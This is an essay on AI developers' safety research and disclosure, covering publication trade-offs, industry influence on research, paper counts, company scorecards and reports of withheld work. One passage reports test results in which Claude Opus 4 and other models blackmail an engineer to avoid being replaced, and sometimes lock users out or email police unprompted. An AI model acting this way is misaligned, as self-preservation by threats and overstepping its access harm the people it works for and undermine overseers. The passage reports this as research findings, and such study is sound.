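A company that finds a way around its model's safeguards has options besides publishing it or keeping quiet. The values below are invented. The benefit comes from other people checking and protecting their systems, and the harm comes from attackers.

| Choice | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Publish after a fix | 80 | 10 | 70 |
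| Share with a closed group | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing after a fix is best, because waiting reduces the benefit by 20 and the harm by 50. Publishing now would be better if its harm were below 30 instead of 60, perhaps because most attackers already knew the trick. Sharing with a closed group would be better if the harm of publishing after the fix were above 35 instead of 10, perhaps because the fix blocked only the exact wording the company had tested.

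If no fix is possible, sharing the result with the closed group scores 45 and publishing it immediately scores 40. That lead is small enough to disappear if the harm of publishing now is 54 instead of 60. Often the company won't know whether it can find a fix. If it tells nobody while it looks, and never publishes if it fails, waiting is worth 70 multiplied by the chance of success, so that chance must exceed about 64% for waiting to beat sharing with the closed group. The company could avoid this risk by sharing the result in confidence while it works on the fix.

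Withholding would be the best choice only if the company were wrong about several numbers at once, because every other option has a positive value. If the company had underestimated all the harms by the same factor, publishing after a fix would remain best until the true harms were six times its estimates. Sharing with the closed group would be best between six and ten times, and withholding would be best beyond that. A tenfold error is easy to imagine for research that could help someone engineer a pathogen, but not for a study of flattery.

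The company's own interests can lead it to rank the choices differently. Suppose it bears a tenth of each benefit and harm, loses 8 through bad press and lost advantage whenever it publishes, and loses 5 when it shares with a closed group. Publishing now is then worth −4 to the company, publishing after a fix −1, and sharing −0.5. It would therefore withhold the result, which is the worst of the four choices for the public. The main weakness of the company-discretion view is that a company can judge the danger correctly and still make this decision.

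### An exception that excludes something

The British officials' exception for results that "might cause harm" would permit that decision. Critics can fairly object that the phrase could justify withholding anything. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards even includes hearing the result of a match before watching it. He also observed that policies restricting information "have often served special interests", and warned that convenient exceptions can weaken the habit of truthful reporting. A usable exception would have to specify the harm, who decides, and when the secrecy ends.

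A company would specify the harm by saying who could misuse the result, how, and how badly. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) does something similar in a related field. It recommends that research organisations share what they learn, but generally not the full technical details of a system they believe to be conscious, because other people could copy the system and mistreat it. Vetted experts and authorities could still see those details.

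Navaie proposes a fuller procedure with four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with dangerous details removed, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. None allows permanent silence. A committee would decide on each restriction. Its members would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and an outside expert, although the company's own safety team could replace the expert where the relevant knowledge is proprietary. If the study claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, the committee would still need a named external reviewer.

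The committee would sign a form covering the threat, the likely size of the harm, possible safeguards such as redaction, the level of disclosure, and a date or condition for reconsidering. A missing answer would be grounds for refusing the restriction. A public log would then list the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the committee members' names. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half new members would review it.

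The review date matters because a danger can pass. In the example, a working fix cuts the harm of publishing from 60 to 10, and a company without a review date might never reconsider.

Navaie intends the disclosure levels to cover trade secrets as well as dangerous information. But the form includes a question about who could misuse the material, and for an ordinary trade secret the answer may be nobody, so a company would be tempted to invent an attacker. A separate category for commercial secrets would remove that temptation and let outsiders see how often companies used the category.

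The log itself could reveal sensitive information. Bostrom noted that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable, and that merely showing that something is possible can help others achieve it. For a few results, such as a new route to a biological weapon, even a vague entry might reveal too much, and a company would do better to tell a government agency in confidence. These results are the best case for saying nothing publicly, though someone outside the company would still know about them.

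## The case for relying on independent researchers

Supporters of outside research think a company's decisions about what to study and how matter just as much as its decision whether to publish a safety finding, so they would leave most research on a developer's products to independent researchers. They don't have to accuse anyone of fraud, because a company that chooses the questions, the methods and the results that appear can produce research that favors the company even when every paper is accurate.

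### Choosing the question

Suppose a developer notices that some teenagers talk to its chatbot for hours a day. It could study whether lonely teenagers seek out chatbots, or whether the chatbot's habit of ending each reply with a question keeps them talking. Both studies are reasonable, but only the second is likely to create pressure to change the product.

Food companies seem to have preferred studying the safer kind of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry, which found that 40% focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed food. Too little exercise does harm health, so all of these studies could be sound and still draw attention away from what the companies sell.

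*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies have influenced research through their choice of what to support. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing bad content, which emphasises users' behaviour over the platforms' design. A company can do this without telling scientists what to conclude, by funding only those whose interests already suit it. Over time, the grants help those scientists publish more and win promotion.

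A company can also avoid researching a question. Four Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality headsets.

### Choosing the method

A drug usually looks better against a placebo than against a good rival drug. According to *The intersections of industry*, a 2006 overview found that most company-funded trials used a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug as the comparison. A developer could similarly test its chatbot's safeguards with single requests, even if most failures occur forty messages into a conversation.

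Twitter's researchers studied whether fact-checking notes written by users reduce the spread of false posts, but they measured engagement only after a note had appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes looked more effective than they would have if the researchers had counted all shares.

The standard of proof also matters. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance would produce a result that strong less than one time in ten if Facebook had no effect. In a later experiment on the 2020 US election, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the team reported no significant effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the same result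 would have counted as an effect on voting under the looser standard. This contrast is weaker evidence against Meta than it seems, because academics outside the company had the final say over methods in the election study, and researchers who run many tests should correct for them.

### Choosing which results appear

The clearest evidence on selective publication comes from trials of antidepressants. American regulators see every trial a company intends to use to win approval for a drug, so researchers can compare all of those trials with the ones published in journals. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 such trials. Regulators considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others.

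A doctor who read all 77 published trials would therefore have found 68% of them positive, when the true share was 50%, even if every paper had reported its results accurately. But ten of the 25 unfavourable trials among them appeared as positive because the papers left out bad outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a better one, which raised the apparent share to 81%.

Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) counted a trial as transparent if its published conclusion matched the regulators'. Among negative trials, the transparent share rose from 11% for older drugs to 47% for newer ones, while all 15 positive trials of the newer drugs were transparent. In the meantime, journals and Congress began requiring companies to register trials and report results,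 though the timing doesn't prove that these rules caused the change.

Nobody outside a technology company has a complete list of its studies. Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper on a measure that failed, and they doubt that this was the company's first attempt to reduce hate speech. Internal review can also lead to disputes over whether to publish a paper. In 2020 Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She says Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

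### What sponsorship does to medical findings

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues measured the combined result of all three choices. Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review drew on 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

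Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, so if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show whether the two groups differed.

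The company studies were no worse on the usual checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. A reviewer who examined the studies one at a time would probably have missed the problem, because the standard checks don't cover whether the company picked a weak comparison or shelved another trial.

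Something other than bias could explain some of the gap, since a company may pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising, but Lundh and colleagues interpret it as bias. Either way, a ratio from drug trials can't simply be applied to AI, where studies rarely share a design and few products have an agreed measure of success.

Shared funding may reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials that companies funded alone and 80.1% of those they funded with others. The two groups of trials may differ in other ways, and 80.1% is still high.

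### The 2020 election study

Meta tried a more ambitious arrangement in 2020, when it worked with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. They agreed in advance that the academics would publish whatever they found without company interference, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans before the experiments, and made the final decisions on design and interpretation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credited them with "full operational and intellectual independence".

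Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project, attending more than 500 hours of meetings and conducting 41 interviews. In *Science*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

Wagner described the partnership's limits to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data on individual users, so the academics checked code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. Meta let them switch existing features on or off but not invent new ones that might reduce polarisation. When one team asked for data on who follows whom, Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after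 all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, so outsiders could miss something because they didn't know to ask about it.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds and accounts to show the smallest effects, and recommended finishing those papers first. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice may have been purely practical. Either way, many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

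One of these experiments, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), compared people using Facebook's ordinary feed, which an algorithm sorts, with people whose feed showed the newest posts first. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to that feed during the experiment to limit false claims of election fraud. Using other data from Meta, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%.

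A fall of that size would greatly affect the comparison between the feeds. If the newest-first feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content, the ordinary feed had 59.1. Without a 24% cut, the ordinary feed would have had about 78, and the reported difference would have shrunk from 40.9% to about 22%. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the fall began on election day, almost six weeks into the experiment. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they hadn't reported the emergency changes.

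The academics had registered their plan, but Meta did not have to register changes to its product. An AI developer could unintentionally create the same problem by updating a chatbot's filters halfway through a study.

### Who counts as independent

Many academics have ties to the companies they study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, looking for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written papers with their employees. It found such a tie in 49% of the articles, but only 20% contained any sign of one. Among 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

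The definition of a tie is broad. It could include an author who wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher three years earlier, even if she was now studying Facebook. A tie also doesn't show that anyone slanted a result. Ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. That pattern fits the worry that companies steer research towards users, but the data can't show that the funding caused it.

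Researchers without company ties can also be biased. An alarming result about a famous chatbot attracts more attention than a reassuring one, and a charity that campaigns against AI may fund people who share its fears. The case for relying on independent researchers is therefore strongest when researchers with different funders and expectations can study the same system.

### What AI companies and universities have studied

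In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the published work of five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to help classify them, identifying 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. For most comparisons they divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

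By this measure, the universities produced more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities'. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. Citations measure attention, which a paper may receive because it describes a widely used model.

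Safety as a whole accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words suggesting work on eight risky uses or problems of deployed systems. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

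| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Influence on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
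| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Together these topics made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did, which makes sense for firms whose customers complain about false answers. They gave medicine and misinformation less than half the universities' share. The shares were the same for persuasion and flattery, where a company might have the most to hide.

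Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because universities rarely studied these topics either. They may have lacked the companies' data on how people use the models. A university with a medical school also has an obvious reason to write about medicine. Whether the companies' emphasis is a fault depends on which risks matter most. Someone who fears losing control of AI would want developers to concentrate on alignment. Strauss and colleagues attribute the emphasis partly to concern about existential risk and partly to business incentives.

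The counts have gaps. The search would miss a paper on emotional dependence unless its abstract included a word such as "addictive" or "persuasive". Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, where companies describe some of their tests for persuasion and misuse. Most importantly, they counted papers by topic, not by findings. Their figures give some support to the worry about the choice of questions, but they can't show whether company results are more favourable than independent ones, as Lundh and colleagues could for medicine.

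### What insiders can add

Defenders of company research reply that insiders often see a failure first. Asbestos companies noticed lung disease among their own workers, and Exxon's scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use both cases to show how companies suppress research, but they also show that the companies' researchers could find the problem. A rule that left all the research to outsiders would also prevent any research while only the developer has a new model.

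Some developers have also published results that embarrassed them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test set in a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as a more capable model with the same values, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The testers had deliberately left it few other options. In other tests, when users were doing something seriously wrong and the instructions encouraged initiative, the model sometimes locked them out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police.

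Headlines announced that Anthropic's AI resorted to blackmail. Some readers thought the model's emails to the police were a feature Anthropic wanted, although the company had described such behaviour as concerning. A month later Anthropic published a similar experiment on 16 models from several developers, which showed that its own model was not unusual. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

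This episode is good evidence that a developer will sometimes publish against its own interest, but weaker evidence that developers do so reliably. Alarming results can also show how capable a model is, and they help a company that markets itself on safety.

Rival developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, each relaxing some safeguards for the other's testers, and published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, but judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well behaved as Claude. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some factual accuracy tests, while its own o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and gave more false answers.

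A rival developer has the skill and computing power to test a company's models properly, and no reason to flatter it. But both companies had to agree to the cross-testing, and either could refuse to repeat it after a bad result. Rivals also share some interests. Two companies that profit from long conversations have little reason to study whether those conversations harm people, so cross-testing is better at correcting their methods than their choice of research questions.

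### What a trustworthy result should come with

Readers can reasonably ask for less evidence when a result damages the company that publishes it. Anthropic, for example, had no obvious motive to hide a lower blackmail rate. But outsiders would still need the emails, instructions and scoring rules to check whether the scenario pushed the model into blackmail.

A reassuring result needs more support, starting with a list of the other tests the company ran. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one version of a test. If the company tries five independent versions, the model has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least one. If the company published only the pass, its report would be accurate, but readers would learn very little about the model unless they knew about the other four attempts.

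The company should also publish a study plan dated before the results, state exactly which version of the model was studied, and disclose any changes to the model or its filters during the study. Disclosing such changes would have prevented much of the argument about Facebook's feed. Readers also need to know who paid, who chose the question and who could have stopped publication, because the data don't show this. Ideally, someone the company didn't choose would then repeat the work.

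Wagner's standard for independent research is stricter. The company should not provide all the funding, and the researchers should have the raw data, learn from insiders how the system works, and help decide which studies come first. The election study did not meet the conditions on funding and raw data, and only partly met the other two. Wagner still trusted its results after watching the researchers work for three years. Few readers of a developer's safety report can rely on an observer like that. Outsiders also need enough access to pursue questions that the company chose not to ask.

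## How much safety research developers do, publish and keep back

Developers don't publish lists of the safety studies they have started, finished or abandoned. Outsiders have to judge their research from papers, policy documents, occasional figures on staff or computing power, and the accounts of former employees. Outsiders can tell from this evidence that a few companies publish most of the work, but they know much less about how much is done in total.

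### Papers on extreme risks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies and includes a recent count of their safety papers. The institute, a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has a position in the debate. In 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models.

It counted publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from people misusing AI or from systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. These included studies of how models work internally, tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. It excluded research aimed mainly at improving capabilities, papers on hallucinations, and the model cards that companies publish with new models.

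| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. The numbers are small for the field. The nine companies together published 41 qualifying papers in 2025. That year NeurIPS, a single machine-learning conference, accepted 5,286 papers on all subjects, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how published research treats safety and ethics.

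The yearly figures seem to show Anthropic speeding up and Google DeepMind slowing down until 2026. If each company kept up its January-to-May pace, Anthropic would finish 2026 with about 19 papers, Google DeepMind with 17 and OpenAI with 12. Five months is a short period to project from, because a single conference deadline can lead to several papers at once.

The compiler also changed partway through. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies through a project called AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute's staff extended it to the end of May 2026 and added the entries for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. Two careful people can disagree about whether a paper on training models with human feedback is safety research or capability research. If the new compilers accepted only eight of every ten papers that Stein-Perlman would have accepted, Anthropic's projected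 19 papers for 2026 would be equivalent to about 24 under his standard, and what looks like a flat year would be a rise of a fifth.

A company with a zero in the table may still do safety work. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had a safety team of at least ten technical staff. The team works on the immediate safety of the company's products, including classifiers and ways to stop users getting around safeguards. The institute credits Z.ai with some safety research built into those products, but none of that work led to a paper that met the criteria.

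The criteria also exclude most research on society. A study of lonely teenagers or junior bookkeepers would not add to a developer's total, because neither subject involves an extreme risk. The count therefore covers only part of what the British government asked for in 2023.

Seven outside experts graded the companies on "existential safety", using the paper counts along with evidence on each company's strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside research. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+, although Anthropic had 18 more papers. Meta, which had nine papers, and Mistral, which had none, both received an F. The experts evidently thought publishing more papers did little to make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

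### Effort, quality and missing results

Even an agreed list of papers would be a poor measure of effort. One paper might take two people a month and another might take thirty people a year, but both count as one. A team can also split a project into four papers or combine four projects into one. If cheap AI agents become good at research, they will make paper counts an even worse measure, because a company could then produce many more papers without spending more on safety.

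If researchers publish short notes instead of papers, outsiders may learn more, and sooner, even as the number of papers falls. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had sped up the sharing of unfinished safety work, partly through a blog launched in December 2025, which covers subjects such as training agents to report their own misbehaviour.

A count of papers also doesn't measure quality. A paper that shows a widely used safeguard to be useless counts the same as one that improves a score on an old benchmark by half a point. Citations don't solve this problem, because they measure attention.

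Unpublished studies are the biggest obstacle to comparing developers' safety research. In a hypothetical example, company A runs 12 safety studies and publishes 10, while company B runs 50 and publishes 20. B has published twice as many papers and done about four times as much research, but it has withheld 30 studies to A's two. Someone who cares most about how much research gets done would prefer B, while someone worried about selective publication would prefer A, which published 83% of its studies to B's 40%. Readers who know only how many papers each company published can't make either comparison.

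No regulator or journal has a full list of AI safety studies like the one American regulators had for antidepressant trials, so nobody can calculate the share that developers publish.

### Which subjects the papers covered

An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), recorded the papers' subjects as well as their number. It covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The researchers looked through the companies' websites and searched a large preprint archive for papers whose first author listed one of the companies as an employer. They kept the 80 papers that could help in building AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in the category that suited it best.

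| Subject | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including on tasks that people find hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when it receives unusual or hostile input | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 |
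| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce a model's tendency to seek power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create simple examples of deceptive models in order to study them | 1 |
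| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AI | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability made up 63% of the papers. Human feedback also has obvious commercial value. Delaney and colleagues therefore considered how each kind of research could benefit companies through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, or a more useful product. They identified three subjects with few or no papers where they didn't expect these incentives to grow much stronger: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They suggested research on these subjects might progress slowly unless governments, charities or academics paid for it.

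Some of the differences may reflect what is safe to publish. The researchers point out that papers on interpretability seldom help an attacker, while some robustness papers describe the defences an attacker has to defeat. A company could therefore put equal effort into both and still publish twice as much on interpretability.

The search had gaps. It would miss a paper written mainly by a university student with help from Anthropic's staff, unless Anthropic also posted it on its website. The first version of the study also left out relevant papers because of a fault in the code, and the team added them in a correction that September. The corrected total from Delaney and colleagues comes to about 2.6 papers a month, close to the 2.3 a month in the Future of Life Institute's later count for the same companies in 2023 and 2024. The similar rates make it less likely that either count missed most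 of the published work, though the two lists may contain different papers.

The subjects have changed since then. In 2026 OpenAI listed safety oversight and control among its research areas, and Anthropic's programme for outside fellows offered mentoring in AI control and model organisms. The table shows what the companies published early in the chatbot boom, so it is a poor guide to what they neglect now.

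### Scores for keeping promises

Other researchers have scored companies against what governments asked of them. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) compared six companies' safety policies with the 42 practices in the British government's paper. A group of 15 people made the comparison, and at least two people checked each score. A policy earned two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing, so the maximum score was 84.

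Across all the practices, Anthropic scored highest with 82% of the available points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. The companies were much closer on research, where all six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues saw this as a possible sign that the government had worded the practice too broadly. They called OpenAI's safety research excellent, and Meta did well in the research category despite scoring lowest overall.

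The Future of Life Institute's paper counts for 2023 look very different, with two papers from OpenAI and none from Meta. Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the review, also contributed to the institute's count. Both results can be right because the British paper asked for research on bias, privacy and other harms as well as extreme risks. The reviewers also scored what the companies' policies described, while the institute counted what the companies had published.

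The 2023 White House commitments produced a similar difficulty. The conference version of Wang and colleagues' study, which used evidence up to the end of 2024, gave the 16 companies an average score of about 53% across all eight commitments. The longer version gives an average of 55% for the research commitment alone. Only Google got full marks on that commitment, and the lowest-scoring companies satisfied one of its four questions.

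The question about empowering trust and safety teams was among the hardest to pass. Only Google and Inflection did, because they had built safety assessments into their launch process and authorised staff to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed it despite having the highest score across all the commitments, 83%. Far more companies showed that they did some safety research, although at least three of the 16 did not earn that point.

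Wang and colleagues called all four questions "exceptionally broad and difficult to judge". The White House had not explained what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy or adequate protection for children. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even when a company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point on children because it worked with two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse.

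The 55% is therefore closer to the share of questions on which companies could show some relevant work than to a measure of how much of their promise they kept. It could overstate their performance, because one good project can earn a point, or just as easily understate it, because public evidence may be missing.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power over four years looked easier to check because it included a number. The computing power was for a "Superalignment" team, which the company set up that July to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team.

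Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

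"20% over four years" was ambiguous. It could mean a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023, running for all four years, or a total equal to a fifth of one year's use, which is 5% a year. The first would provide four times as much computing power. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never settled how to calculate the share.

The four years run until the middle of 2027, and OpenAI could argue that safety work in other teams counts towards the total. But it doesn't appear to have published any account of the computing power it has used under the pledge, so outsiders rely on information from people who worked there.

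### Staff, money and computing power in 2026

Current figures are scarce, even when companies are asked for them. The Future of Life Institute asked the nine companies in a survey roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Five companies responded, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" on its product safety team. OpenAI listed eight lines of work, including one on dangerous capabilities and another on models that scheme against their developers. Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three gave staff numbers.

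Anthropic moved a substantial number of employees, more than 100, to safety projects in November 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether this doubled the safety staff or increased it by a tenth, because they don't know how many people already worked on safety.

The nearest public figure for computing power, which Gan uses, is the share of at least 73% that one developer used for purposes other than serving paying customers. That share includes training stronger models as well as any safety research, so it puts no useful limit on the share used for safety. Gan's model assumes that 5% of computing power goes to safety, which no company has confirmed.

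A developer might find it hard to state what share of its computing power goes to safety research. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. To report a share, the company would have to record what each job was for and decide how to classify jobs that served both safety and capability.

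Grants to outside researchers are easier to count. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The index also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

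Larger sums are harder to interpret. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to health, including curing diseases, and to technical ways to make society resilient to AI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year, with resilience as a core focus. Resilience includes independent testing and basic safety research, but the totals don't show how much will go to either.

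### Reports that companies held work back

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish research. They described a stricter review, in which researchers might have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, and a six-month delay for generative AI papers that the company considered strategic. Some said the company was reluctant to release findings that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than a rival's. One person said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation.

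DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses, and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. The person also said that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes spared researchers from spending months on work that would never get approval.

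These accounts conflict on the ChatGPT paper, but agree that strategic considerations affected what was published. The paper counts don't show how much safety research this affected. DeepMind's total fell only from 11 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, a year when the compiler also changed, and the company then published seven papers in the first five months of 2026. Much of the research that the Financial Times described was probably about capability, which the Future of Life Institute leaves out. A six-month delay would also move some papers into the next year without reducing their number in the long run.

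Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy and preferred to release favourable findings. At least two members of its economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

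After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in an internal message that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. He reasoned that OpenAI was putting the technology into the world and people would expect it to take responsibility for the results. A spokesperson told Wired that the team produced rigorous analysis to help the company, policymakers and the public understand AI's effects, including possible disruption.

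Kwon's argument is a good reason to do more than publish, but not to publish less. Still, the evidence that OpenAI suppressed results comes from people inside the company, and outsiders have no list of its economic studies to check it against. The dispute also shows how much a count of papers on extreme risks can miss, since OpenAI's total would still be 28 if it had withheld every study it ran on unemployment.

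Developers can also leave out small facts that matter to other researchers. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether the model they released was the version tested in the last round of safety tests. Google DeepMind answered that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. The changes may well have been harmless, but readers of the summary had no reason to suspect them. The company said it gives more detail in its full safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it regards as its last new flagship model for this purpose.

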